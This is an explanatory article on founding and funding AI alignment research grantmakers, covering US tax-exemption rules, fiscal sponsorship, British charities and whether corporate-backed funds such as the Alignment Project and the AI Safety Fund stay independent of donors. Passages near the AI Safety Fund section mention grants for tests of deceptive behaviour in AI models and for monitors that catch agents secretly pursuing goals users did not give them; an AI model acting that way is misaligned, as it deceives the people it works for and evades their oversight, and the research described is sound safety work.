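Most board seats should go to people who neither work for the fund nor finance it, because the board has to be able to refuse the main donor's requests. State law sets the minimum number of directors, often one or three, and in many states a founder, a friend and the main donor could legally make up the whole board.

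The corporation then gets a free tax number from the IRS and opens a bank account. It can now receive money, but donors can't rely on a deduction until the IRS recognises it as a 501(c)(3) organisation. According to the IRS, most applicants file Form 1023, which they submit through the government's payment site. They describe their activities and budget on the form, and a grantmaker must also explain how it chooses recipients and what records it keeps. The fee was $600 in 2025, according to *Instructions for IRS Form 1023*, a private guide.

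In early March 2026, the IRS was issuing 80% of its Form 1023 decisions within 191 days. It had not yet assigned a reviewer to anyone who applied after 8 September 2025, so a fund that filed in mid-September had already waited more than five months for one. Nonprofit Issues' *How do we acknowledge gifts when IRS hasn't recognized name change?* gives the same 191-day figure for late January and mentions that an IRS attorney told a court the agency had lost 40% of its attorneys. Staff who aren't attorneys handle most applications, but a founder probably shouldn't plan on the wait getting shorter.

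Form 1023-EZ is much faster. Its fee was $275, and 80% of decisions took no more than 22 days. Applicants complete an eligibility worksheet and attest that they qualify. The form is only for organisations that expect to receive no more than $50,000 a year, so a funder that plans to make three $20,000 grants in its first year is too big to use it. An ineligible applicant that uses the form risks a rejection, or a favourable letter that it can't safely rely on.

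An applicant can ask the IRS to review a full Form 1023 out of turn. One accepted reason, according to the IRS's *Applying for exemption*, is a pending grant whose loss would harm the organisation's ability to keep operating. A fund might qualify if its main donor will give only if it is a recognised charity by a fixed date, and its request should state the donor, the sum and the deadline. If the IRS still hasn't decided after 270 days, the applicant can ask a court to rule, though few new charities would want to begin with a lawsuit. Days the applicant spends answering the agency's questions don't count towards the 270, according to RSM, an accounting firm.

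The IRS (2026) announced in January that it would again accept requests for group exemptions. A group exemption lets a central organisation extend its tax exemption to affiliates it supervises. It is meant for networks of similar organisations, so a lone alignment fund would have to find a parent and accept its supervision. Ordinary fiscal sponsorship is probably simpler.

A charity that applies within 27 months of incorporating can usually have its exemption backdated to the day it was formed. Gifts made while the application is pending are deductible only if the IRS approves it. A donor giving $500 may take that risk, but most foundations and donor-advised funds won't. The charity must also file its annual return on schedule while it waits for the decision.

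### Permission to ask, and policies for saying no

About 40 states require charities to register before asking residents for money, and usually to renew each year. Fees, exemptions and the rules on when a website's donation page counts as asking vary by state. A fund that approaches three wealthy people in California has little registration work to do, but one that wants thousands of small donors across the country may have to register in most of those states or pay a firm to do it. California also regulates online platforms that raise money for other charities, so a fund that lets visitors choose among several charities should check those rules too.

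Under Model A sponsorship, the fund is part of the sponsor, so the sponsor solicits the donations and its state fundraising registrations apply. The fund's founders should check which states those registrations cover before starting a national campaign.

The charity should also settle its gift-acceptance policy before the first offer arrives, because it's hard to write neutral rules once someone has offered $2 million. The policy sets out who may accept a gift, which donors the charity refuses, what restrictions it will agree to, how it treats anonymous money and how it checks that the donor can pay. It can be short. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, stated on its website that it did not accept money from for-profit organisations, or any donation it believed might compromise the independence or accuracy of its work.

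A conflict-of-interest policy isn't strictly a legal requirement for tax exemption, but Form 1023 has a question about it, so it's wise to adopt one before applying. The policy has to cover the people who recommend grants as well as the directors.

Finally, the charity needs grant agreements and a way of paying people. A basic agreement states what the grant is for, what reports the recipient owes and when the charity can stop payment or recover unspent money. It should also say who may publish the results, so that a researcher doesn't finish a study and only then learn that the funder expected to approve it. Making payments can be difficult. Scott Alexander, who ran a grants round through his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2021, concluded that "Sending money is terrible" and had Manifund handle the payments for later rounds.

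### The public support test

US law treats a new 501(c)(3) organisation as a private foundation unless it shows that it is a public charity. A pass-through funder normally does this by meeting the public support test, which requires at least one third of its support over five years to come from the public, governments and other public charities.

However, one donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support, and the law treats a donor and close relatives as one person. Suppose a fund receives $10 million over five years, with $9 million from one donor and $1 million from small donors. The cap is 2% of $10 million, or $200,000. Adding the full $1 million from small donors brings public support to $1.2 million, or 12% of the total.

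The fund has missed the one-third mark but is above 10%, the minimum for the more flexible facts-and-circumstances test. To pass that test, the charity also has to show that it's organised to attract new public support continuously, and the IRS weighs other evidence, such as whether the board represents the public or only the donor. The fund's margin above 10% is thin. If the same large donor gave $9 million and small donors gave less than about $783,000, public support would drop below 10% and the fund would fail this test too.

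The table compares this fund with others. "Small donors" here means people who each give less than the cap.

| Support over five years | Counted as public | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One donor gives $9m, small donors give $1m | $1.2m | 12% | Must pass the facts-and-circumstances test |
| Two unrelated donors give $5m each | $0.4m | 4% | Private foundation |
| One donor gives $9m, small donors give $4.2m | $4.46m | 34% | Public charity |
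| 17 unrelated donors give equal shares of $10m | $3.4m | 34% | Public charity |
| A government gives $9m, small donors give $1m | $10m | 100% | Public charity |

The second row is worrying for AI safety because a stand-alone charity with the same two donors as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round would be at 4%. In the fourth row, sixteen equal donors bring the share to 32%, so a fund that relies entirely on large gifts needs seventeen donors. It would be hard to name seventeen unrelated people who give to alignment research on that scale.

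Some rules make this test easier to pass. For its first five years, a new charity only has to show that it can reasonably expect to pass, which gives the founding donor time to attract others. A charity can also exclude from the calculation an unusually large and unexpected gift from an unconnected donor, although a founder's planned annual gift wouldn't qualify. Grants from most other public charities count in full unless a donor earmarked them. That has generally included grants from charities that run donor-advised funds, but the IRS said in 2017 that it was considering treating those grants as coming from the individual donor, so it would be risky to rely on them for a fund's status.

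A sponsored fund has no public support test of its own, because its donations count as part of the sponsor's support. They make little difference to a large sponsor but might matter to a small one. If a sponsor that has received $2 million over five years, all from small donors, takes on the fund in the example, its total rises to $12 million and the cap to $240,000. Its public support is then $3.24 million, or 27%. One project's donor would have taken the sponsor from 100% public support to below the one-third mark, which would affect every other project there. Founders who expect a very large gift should tell a prospective sponsor early.

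### What changes for a private foundation

The rules for private foundations make it harder for a pass-through funder to give the small, informal grants it exists to make, though several of the field's largest donors do fund alignment research through private foundations.

The ban on self-dealing covers almost any sale, loan or lease between the foundation and its managers, its major donors, their families or companies they control. It applies even when the price is fair. If the main donor controlled a company that sold computing time, the foundation couldn't buy any from it for a grantee, even at a discount. The foundation also can't pay off a pledge that the donor was legally bound to honour.

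The minimum payout is less of a burden. A foundation must distribute roughly 5% of its investment assets each year, and a funder that passes on nearly everything it receives will meet that requirement anyway.

The expenditure responsibility rule takes up staff time. When the foundation funds an organisation that isn't a public charity, it has to investigate the recipient beforehand, sign an agreement that restricts how the recipient uses the money, collect reports and report to the IRS itself. A $15,000 grant to an unincorporated team of three would trigger all of this. For grants to individuals for study or research, the IRS must also approve the foundation's selection procedure in advance. An existing foundation requests approval on Form 8940. In March 2026, 80% of decisions on that form took up to 215 days, but the foundation can treat its procedure as approved if the IRS hasn't objected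 within 45 days.

Donors can deduct cash gifts to a public charity up to 60% of their income, but gifts to a private foundation only up to 30%. If the foundation distributes all of the year's contributions by the middle of the third month of the next year, though, its donors get the same treatment as donors to a public charity. A funder that makes grants in one annual round could meet this deadline, but not if it keeps a reserve for urgent applications.

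### Gifts that need extra steps

Once the funder is a recognised public charity, it can easily accept money from donor-advised funds. Before then, doing so may be nearly impossible because, as Manifund points out, most of these funds give only to established 501(c)(3) charities. Section 4966 of the tax code, which imposes the 20% tax on grants from donor-advised funds to individuals, also taxes grants to most other recipients unless the charity that runs the fund exercises expenditure responsibility. Under section 4967, a donor who recommends a grant and receives more than an incidental benefit from it can owe a tax of 125% of that benefit.

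Ordinary fundraising perks can cause problems under that second rule. The AI Safety Research Fund, a small donor-supported project, seems to have offered its larger donors an annual dinner, co-authorship and custom research requests. This information comes from Granted AI, a directory that copies grant listings and warns that they may be out of date. Donors who gave through a donor-advised fund would be unwise to accept the dinner, and research done to order for a donor's business would be a more serious problem.

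A funder can also create a donor-advised fund by accident if it tracks a particular donor's contributions separately and lets that donor expect to advise on their use. A pooled fund avoids this because no donor has a separate account. Manifund now invites people with at least $50,000 to donate in 2026 to direct their own grants through its regranting programme, which it promotes partly as a way to fund individuals. Anyone copying this model should get a lawyer's opinion on whether each donor's budget is a donor-advised fund, because that determines whether the grants to individuals are subject to the tax.

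Company shares need more preparation. For listed shares, the charity needs a brokerage account and a policy of selling promptly. The donor can generally deduct the market value of shares held for over a year and pays no tax on the gain. Shares in a private company are harder because the company may have to approve the transfer or have the right to buy them first. A qualified appraiser has to value them if the donor claims a deduction of more than $10,000. If a sale is already practically certain when the donor gives the shares, the IRS can tax the donor on the gain as if they had sold the shares and donated the cash.

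These donors can often deduct much more if they give to a public charity. Suppose an early employee holds private shares that cost $10,000 and are now worth $1 million. By giving them to a public charity, the employee could deduct $1 million, spread over several years if it exceeds the annual limit. A gift to an ordinary private foundation would allow a deduction of $10,000. A new fund seeking shares from the staff of private companies therefore has a strong reason to make sure it passes the public support test, or to use a sponsor that does.

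### Grants abroad

To pay a foreign group, a private foundation or donor-advised fund can either obtain an equivalency determination or exercise expenditure responsibility. For an equivalency determination, a qualified tax adviser reviews the group's documents and finances and concludes in writing that it is equivalent to a US public charity. This is more convenient for repeated grants, because one determination covers several. But the adviser normally also applies the public support test, which an established alignment group in Berlin with two large funders could easily fail. For a single grant to a small team, expenditure responsibility will often be the only practical choice.

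A public charity granting its own money doesn't have to follow either procedure. The usual duties of discretion, control and record-keeping still apply, so many charities follow expenditure responsibility anyway. The charity must also check recipients against US sanctions lists and report larger totals of foreign spending on its annual return. This work is easy for one grant to Oxford, but forty grants in fifteen countries require someone whose job is to do it.

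### Starting in Britain

Founders in England and Wales usually register for free with the Charity Commission, the charities regulator. They must show that their purposes are exclusively charitable and benefit the public. There is no public support test, so a British charity with a single donor is still an ordinary charity. Taxpayers can give through Gift Aid, which lets the charity reclaim 25p from the tax authority for every £1 donated.

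Registration may not be quick. The company behind the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre rather than a funder, incorporated in June 2023 and adopted new articles in July 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. It became a registered charity on 14 January 2025, according to the Commission's *Governance SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. The nineteen-month gap suggests how long a group can operate before it has charitable status, but it doesn't show how long registration takes, because the company may have applied late in that period.

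Since American donors generally can't deduct gifts to a British charity, a fund with donors in both countries may need an entity in each.

Donors can avoid founding a new organisation by backing a government grant programme, such as the Alignment Project at the UK AI Security Institute, because the government already has staff, a bank account and standard grant terms. But they then depend on the department's rules and priorities, and donations from British individuals wouldn't normally qualify for Gift Aid.

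### How three organisations began under sponsors

In 2025 the software engineer Jaeson Booker proposed the AI Safety Research Fund to finance early and unconventional projects with money from people outside the field's usual circles. Anti Entropy, a US charity, had agreed to sponsor it on condition that it first raised some money. Booker was in a bind, because he needed a sponsor to receive deductible donations and needed money to get the sponsor. He tried to get out of it by posting the proposal on Manifund, where he sought at least $25,000 in pledges to begin and $100,000 in total. He also circulated an AI Safety Fund form on which people could say what they might give without committing to anything. (The form left out the word "Research", which gave the project the same name as the Frontier Model Forum's fund. A name search before launch would have caught this.)

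According to the AI Safety Research Fund's prospectus, the fund found a different sponsor, the Institute for Education, Research, and Scholarships, which is also a US charity, and marked this step complete in July 2025. It began accepting donations that September and planned its first grants for October. A copy of the prospectus from December still doesn't mark those grants complete, and Granted AI's listing from May 2026 doesn't mention any. The listing is weak evidence, and the fund may have made grants since. The fund went from recruiting a team to accepting donations in about four months, less time than the IRS takes over many applications, and the legal set-up doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

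Several people had warned about the other obstacles when Booker posted the proposal. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, asked what record of grantmaking or evidence of good judgement would lead donors to choose the fund over existing ones. Ryan Kidd, who heads the research training programme MATS, asked why it wouldn't run into the same shortage of money and competent grantmakers as everyone else. He suggested that Booker help the ARM Fund expand or try regranting on Manifund first. Booker replied that he was betting that new donors, whom he thought existing funds weren't trying to reach, could multiply the money available tenfold. He said he wasn't claiming better judgement. His answer is a fair reason to start a new fundraising campaign but a weaker reason to start a new grantmaker, because the campaign could have sent its donors to a fund with an established record.

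The prospectus also described a planned website where donors could give directly to a chosen researcher. Under the rules on earmarked gifts, the sponsor would have to present the donor's choice as a preference that the sponsor could override. A fund that advertises direct giving should agree on the wording with its sponsor before the page goes live.

FAR.AI went from being a sponsored project to being an independent charity. In 2022 it used Players Philanthropy Fund, a US sponsor. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed FAR AI, Inc. itself as the recipient of FAR.AI's general support. FAR.AI has since become a funder too, with $12 million from Open Philanthropy to grant to academics and independent researchers. Even as an independent charity, it didn't have enough people to assess applications. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, it could consider only researchers whom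 trusted experts had nominated.

Smaller projects in the same 2026 round still used sponsors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund directed money to Ashgro for AI Safety Camp, a research training programme. It also directed two grants totalling $48,000 to Players Philanthropy Fund for AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research. A sponsor charging 7% would keep $3,360 of that. This fee would probably not cover a year's accounts and insurance, let alone an application for tax exemption.

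GovAI completed its separation from Effective Ventures in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), although an outdated page on its website still described the sponsorship as current and temporary in May 2026. GovAI now has its own US 501(c)(3) organisation, which wholly controls a British non-profit company. Its *Team* page confirmed this structure in November 2026. The structure resembles the controlled foreign subsidiary that the IRS accepted in its 1963 ruling.

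While Effective Ventures sponsored GovAI, the Effective Ventures board had authority over it, and GovAI's advisory board could only make recommendations. When GovAI left, the advisory board became a board of directors, two of its members departed, and GovAI vetted dozens of candidates for new seats. GovAI hired a director of operations and three associates in the first half of 2024, partly to take over work the sponsor had done, and its operations team more than doubled over the year. It reported no disruption to its programmes. But GovAI spent $6.07 million that year and had about 30 full-time staff by the end, so it could take on the extra work far more easily than a new fund with two employees.

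### Waiting for full status or starting under a sponsor

Whether a sponsor or an independent charity is cheaper depends mostly on how much money the fund expects to handle. If running an independent charity properly cost $100,000 a year (an invented figure that covers a part-time administrator, accounts, insurance and legal advice), a sponsor charging 7% would be cheaper until the fund took in about $1.43 million a year. At GovAI's 2024 spending, 7% would come to about $425,000, enough to pay several operations staff. A pass-through funder has more reason than a research group to negotiate the fee, because it will pass most of the money on as grants and a recipient's own sponsor may take another share.

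Most new alignment funds seem better off starting under a sponsor. They can begin in months, they don't need seventeen large donors, and they can find out whether anyone will give them money before they build an institution. The drawbacks are that the sponsor's board has the final word on every grant and that the fund's money is at risk if the sponsor fails. A fund with secure backing and several million dollars a year has a better case for setting up its own charity. Even then, it can use a sponsor while the IRS considers its application, provided the sponsorship agreement lets it leave.

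A group that mainly wants to choose projects may not need either arrangement. Lightcone Commons and Manifund already pay out grants that other people choose. In Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* round, outside reviewers assess applications for $5,000 to $50,000 and Manifund distributes the money. Applicants don't need a legal entity. EA Funds launched its Transformative AI Fund within an organisation that already made grants, so it could focus on hiring a full-time team instead of forming a charity.

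Founders who decide to wait can still recruit advisers, write the application form and test their judgement by publishing recommendations that donors can act on themselves. They can also collect pledges, but should make clear that these are non-binding and that the fund can't yet promise a tax deduction. A binding pledge causes problems if the donor later wants to pay it from a private foundation. Since many states treat a request for a pledge as a request for money, the founders may have to register before asking for pledges.

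## The case for separating donors from the choice of projects

The first of the three views is that an AI company's money is acceptable as long as someone else decides which projects it funds. Supporters often call this separation a firewall. The Alignment Project is the largest fund of this kind, and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund is older and smaller.

### Why take the companies' money

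A company that builds a risky system and profits from it has a duty to help pay for making it safe. Otherwise the cost falls on taxpayers and philanthropists. The largest developers have accepted a version of this duty. In 2023 they promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* presented the AI Safety Fund as an important part of keeping that promise.

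The companies also can't do all the research themselves. OpenAI concedes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that AI developers have no special advantage in many kinds of research. It wants outside teams to pursue ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. A company has commercial reasons to focus on techniques that suit its current products, so a mathematician with an unfashionable theory may have to seek funding elsewhere.

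Separating donors from the choice of projects is meant to make their money safe to accept. On this view, the source of the money matters only if the donor can use it to steer the work. Suppose a company gives £5 million to a panel it didn't appoint, the panel funds ten projects, and the company learns their names when everyone else does. If one of the projects embarrasses the company, the company can't cancel the grant, because it had no say in awarding it. Refusing the £5 million would leave the ten researchers without funding and wouldn't make any of them more honest.

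Some regulated industries already separate funding from decisions. American drug companies pay fees that cover much of the cost of reviewing their drugs, and the regulator still decides which drugs to approve. But the law sets those fees, so a company can't pay less the year after a bad review, whereas a donor to an alignment fund can give less if it dislikes the fund's decisions.

### How the Alignment Project chooses

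The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. Its first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, two Canadian research bodies and two British public research funders. The Institute set out its funding priorities in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, deliberately favouring areas it thought the field underrated. A board of seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, advises on the fund's direction.

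Applicants had until 10 September 2025 to send an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. The Institute judged these on five criteria, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*: whether the proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it. The judges were experts called Research Sponsors, who then spent three or four weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its proposal.

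A sponsor who has helped write a proposal will probably want it to win, so the rules kept sponsors off the panel that assessed full proposals, as UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains. The panel made recommendations, and a selection board made the final decisions.

More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. About seven in eight applications failed at the first stage, which was scheduled to take one week. The independent panel could choose only from the proposals the sponsors had let through.

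On 20 February 2026, the government announced the 60 grants to projects in eight countries. OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government body and several philanthropic and investment funds had by then added £12 million, bringing the total to over £27 million. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

The projects don't look like research the companies ordered for themselves. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Bengio, received money for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning it shouldn't pursue goals of its own. This departs from the approach of several of the fund's corporate backers, which are building increasingly autonomous agents. In other projects, economists at Yale and MIT are studying the rules and incentives that could govern deployed AI systems,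 and a Stanford team is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

The selection rules have a large exception, though. Under the guidance, each funder in the coalition "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Funders other than the Institute could also issue their own grant terms, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. A backer could therefore, in principle, read the proposals and fund the ones it liked, which makes the Alignment Project less of a common pool than its name suggests.

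Some of this has an innocent explanation, because several backers are investors who take shares in the start-ups they fund and have to judge them as businesses. But the exception applies to every funder, including the AI companies.

The grant terms could also affect what researchers publish. When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, the Institute replied that any restrictions would depend on the project and the source of its money. An independent panel's choice of author matters much less if a donor can hold back the paper. Researchers own the intellectual property they develop, but the Alignment Project receives a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others, seemingly including companies.

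The second round hasn't happened. In February 2026 the Institute said applications would open that summer. By August it had closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

### Following OpenAI's $7.5 million

OpenAI announced its $7.5 million grant on 19 February 2026, the day before the government named it as a backer, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). The grant was worth about £5.6 million, a fifth of the fund and nearly half of what the new backers added. It would pay for about twelve projects at the fund's average grant size.

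Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that runs research funds for donors, helps administer the grant and is also listed as a backer of the Alignment Project. OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether Renaissance Philanthropy holds the money and pays the researchers or only helps with the paperwork. Either way, the Institute chooses the projects. OpenAI says its grant doesn't create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process", and that the money lets the fund support more of the projects it has already vetted.

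Outsiders can check parts of that claim. OpenAI and the British government give the same amount. The Institute published its criteria and research agenda in summer 2025, months before OpenAI publicly joined. Full proposals were due on 15 October and decisions by 19 November, so if the Institute kept to its timetable, the panel finished three months before OpenAI's announcement. The list of winners is also public, so anyone can look through it for projects that a company might dislike.

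But outsiders can't check whether OpenAI scored any proposals. If its statement is accurate, it declined to use a right that the published rules gave to funders. Outsiders also can't tell which projects OpenAI's money paid for, or what OpenAI had seen when it decided how much to give.

A donor can influence a fund without changing anyone's ranking, which is why it matters what OpenAI had seen. Suppose a panel has ranked 80 projects and has money for the first 48. A company looks at the next twelve, likes them and pays for them. If those twelve had included an audit of the company's own safety record, it might have given less, or given to a different fund. The panel's ranking would be the same either way, and the company could truthfully say that it hadn't influenced the selection.

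None of this is evidence that OpenAI interfered. The Institute could settle most of the doubt by publishing the grant agreement and the ranked list as it stood before OpenAI committed its money. It could remove the names of unsuccessful applicants from the list. The agreement would show whether OpenAI had any right to score proposals, see results early or attach conditions.

### A fund run by the companies' own association

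The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with over $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an outside administrator that later closed, separated the fund's donors from the choice of projects. This separation was incomplete from the start, because the advisory committee that supported Meridian included experts from AI companies.

In its first round, in 2024, the fund approached researchers itself instead of holding an open competition, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients, who worked on tests for biological risks, other dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour in AI models.

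The second round used open calls. AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) offered up to $500,000 for research projects of no more than a year on AI agents. It said that the fund was "independent of its funders" and that applicants could win a grant even if they were critical of those funders. Applicants also had to meet a conflict-of-interest policy. Meridian was still running the fund when applications closed on 31 January 2025, but the Forum was running it by November, when it awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. Researchers who had applied to an independent administrator therefore got their grants from the donors' own association. The Forum chose from over 100 proposals through what it called "a rigorous review process", but Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* doesn't identify the reviewers.

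| | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | July 2025 | October 2023 |
| Size | Over £27m | About $12m |
| Technology companies among the donors | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Other backers | Public bodies in three countries, philanthropies, investors | Four philanthropic donors |
| Who selects | UK AISI's panel and board, though funders may also score | Meridian at first, then the Frontier Model Forum |
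| Grants so far | 60 projects | $4m to 12 recipients, then over $5.2m to 11 |
| What comes next | A similar programme is unlikely in 2026 | Narrow projects, using what remains |

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum's board work for AI companies or their parent groups, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Four of them work for companies that paid into the fund.

An association of rivals offers some protection, because if a study would embarrass only Anthropic, its competitors have no reason to block it and might even welcome it. But this doesn't help with research that would trouble every developer. They might all prefer to fund tests of finished models over research into whether to train the next one.

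The fund's scope can have the same effect. Under Meridian, the fund paid only for research on model versions that companies had already deployed. The rule had a practical justification, since outside researchers rarely have access to unreleased models. But under that rule, even an impartial panel couldn't have funded a study of a model before its release.

The grants are some evidence in the Forum's favour. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, won money to build monitors that catch AI agents secretly pursuing goals their users didn't give them. In the first round, the research group SecureBio produced a 322-question test of whether a model can give practical help with laboratory work on viruses. Either project could produce results that a company would rather not see. But developers need safety tests anyway, so these grants don't show whether the Forum would pay for work its members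 didn't want at all. Since June 2025 no single company has been able to choose the fund's projects alone, but the companies' association now chooses them, which isn't the separation the first view requires.

### What a donor can still decide

Even a perfect firewall leaves a donor free to decide which programme to support. Suppose one fund pays for technical methods of controlling AI systems, another investigates whether companies keep their safety promises, and both have equally honest panels. If the companies give £20 million to the first and nothing to the second, they change what the field studies, even though the panels choose all the projects.

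The Alignment Project is easy for a company to support because it funds research on how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions and how to build systems that don't attempt them, but not on whether a company should build a system in the first place. That scope is reasonable for a technical fund, but the government has its own reasons for choosing it. The government wants people to adopt AI, and at the launch it described alignment as "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

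Giving to the first fund can shrink the research that the second supports, even though, as a defender can point out, it takes no money from the second. Few researchers have experience in alignment, so a £1 million grant in one area will draw some of them away from others.

Donors can also decide whether to give again. A panel that hopes for another £5 million next year has a reason to avoid projects that would annoy the donor, even if nobody at the company complains. This influence is hard to detect, because the panel may reject a proposal for several reasons at once. The cancelled second round of the Alignment Project shows that researchers can't count on a large pool being refilled, which makes the goodwill of any donor who might refill it more valuable. The cancellation isn't evidence of donor pressure, and the Institute gave no reason for it on the fund's page.

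Researchers need computing power and access to models from the companies, as well as money. The Alignment Project can offer cloud computing and credits for using commercial models. Credits let a team send a model questions and study its answers, but a team investigating whether a model withholds information may need to examine its internal workings. For a proprietary model, only the developer can allow that. The company could therefore block a project, or permit only a weaker version, even if an independent panel ranked it first. OpenAI says that outsiders often find it difficult to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power.

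The Institute also has something to lose by offending a donor, even though it is a government body. It advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits, and it needs the companies' cooperation to keep that access. A dispute over one £300,000 grant could put the access at risk, and the access is much more useful to the Institute than the grant.

Still, an imperfect separation between donors and the choice of projects is better than none. In August 2026, Semafor reported that OpenAI was funding think tanks directly, partly with credits for its models. With no separate panel choosing the recipients, a think tank that wants more support has to please OpenAI itself, whereas an alignment researcher who wants another grant from the Institute first has to persuade a panel that also has other donors.

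### How defenders answer these objections

Defenders can point first to the number of backers. The Alignment Project lists sixteen, including the Institute. If OpenAI had stayed out, the fund would still have had over £21 million, enough for about 48 grants of average size. Losing OpenAI's money would have hurt the programme but not closed it, so the Institute could have refused an improper request.

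However, having sixteen backers provides less protection than it seems to. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic, so the four technology companies don't have four separate sets of interests. The February announcements gave a figure only for OpenAI's contribution, so outsiders can tell that the four companies together supplied at least a fifth of the money, but not how much more.

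Public co-funding is a better safeguard in some respects. A government doesn't need the research to help sell a product, and its officials have to account to a legislature for their spending. Public money can also pay for work that no company would choose to support. But it only protects a programme from losing a corporate donor if it can sustain the programme alone, and the Alignment Project's public backing didn't secure a second round in 2026. Governments also want good relations with AI companies. DSIT's February press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, presented the companies' support as a way to build public trust in AI, which is useful publicity for a donor.

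Multi-year commitments address the problem of renewal most directly. Suppose a company plans to give £9 million over three years. If it decides each year whether to pay the next £3 million, it can withhold the remaining £6 million after reading the first year's findings. Paying the full £9 million at the start, with no right to take it back, lets the panel fund a critical study in the first year without risking the money for later years. That money could be lost if whoever holds it becomes insolvent, so the fund would need the same protections as any project that leaves a large balance with a sponsor.

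Such a commitment would need to include computing power and model access as well as cash. A company could promise in advance to give the same access to every project the panel selects, subject to security checks that someone else carries out. This would make it harder for the company to favour friendly researchers after seeing the list. OpenAI's grant doesn't go that far. It adds to the funding for a single round, and OpenAI can decide whether to give again after seeing the projects' results.

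## The case for delegating the choice to individual experts

The second view is that research stays independent when many people separately choose what to fund. A panel like the Alignment Project's reaches one decision on each proposal, so anyone who wants to sway the outcome has to influence only one body. If twenty experts each have a budget, one of them can still fund a project that the other nineteen dislike. Supporters also believe that people who work close to the research hear about promising projects before any committee does.

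### Why one person might choose better than a committee

Manifund, which has run a regranting programme every year since 2023, expects people who make grants alone and are personally responsible for the results to back more speculative work than a committee would. A committee of five can easily settle on proposals that no member strongly opposes, and an unusual research idea is likely to draw at least one objection.

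Manifund also argues that part-time grantmakers can have an advantage over full-time ones because each has less money to give away. Suppose a researcher knows three people who would each do excellent work with $30,000. After funding them, the researcher's next idea is probably weaker. A professional who has to give away $20 million will run out of their best ideas long before the last $100,000, whereas twenty researchers with $100,000 each could spend nearly all of it on theirs. The argument only works if the researchers know different people, since most of them would add nothing if they all named the same three.

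The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, argues in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that projects whose merits any funder can see have probably found funding already. A donor who comes across one that still needs money therefore has to wonder whether other funders saw a problem with it. Someone who knows the researcher personally can often tell whether those funders turned the project down or never heard of it.

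Manifund's best example is a small grant from October 2023. Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, had experiments ready to start but wasn't sure whether he should ask for support, so a fund that waits for applications could easily have missed him. The regrantor Joel Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time, which Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 for signs that its welfare might matter.

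Delegation also changes how people treat the donor. According to Zvi, Jaan Tallinn created the Survival and Flourishing Fund largely so that he could truthfully tell people he didn't make the funding decisions. Otherwise he would have had to wonder whether everyone he talked to wanted a grant. Delegation also protects the research, because a scientist gains little by telling Tallinn what he wants to hear.

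Outside AI, the philanthropist Melinda French Gates has tried delegation on a much larger scale, giving twelve people $20 million each to distribute by the end of 2026. According to My Modern Met's *Melinda French Gates Let 12 People Decide How To Give Away*, 91% of their donations went to organisations that her organisation, Pivotal, had never funded. Pivotal supplied that figure, and groups new to Pivotal may have plenty of other donors. Still, the figure suggests that a dozen people can reach well beyond one foundation's contacts.

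### How Manifund's regranting works

Donors can give to Manifund's programme as a whole, to a regrantor they trust or to someone they nominate. Manifund asks large donors to add 5% for its running costs. It looks for regrantors with a record of spotting talent early and mostly avoids existing grantmakers, who can already find money for projects they like. It would like each regrantor to spend at least five hours a month talking to grantees and writing up grants.

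A regrantor can pick a proposal from Manifund's website, where anyone may post one, or approach a researcher who hasn't asked for funding. Manifund encourages fast, small grants to people in the regrantor's own network. It is less keen on funding organisations that have raised over $1 million, because large funders probably know about them. The regrantor recommends an amount and explains why on the project's public page, where other regrantors can read the reasons and add their own money.

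Regrantors decide alone, but Manifund must approve each grant because the rules on discretion and control require this of a charity that holds the money. For example, Manifund's Austin Chen wrote on the page for AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI, that he was excited to approve the project. He also gave it $10,000 as a regrantor. After approval, the recipient signs an agreement and Manifund sends the money, which in urgent cases can arrive less than a week after the recommendation. Regrantors who choose well can get larger budgets.

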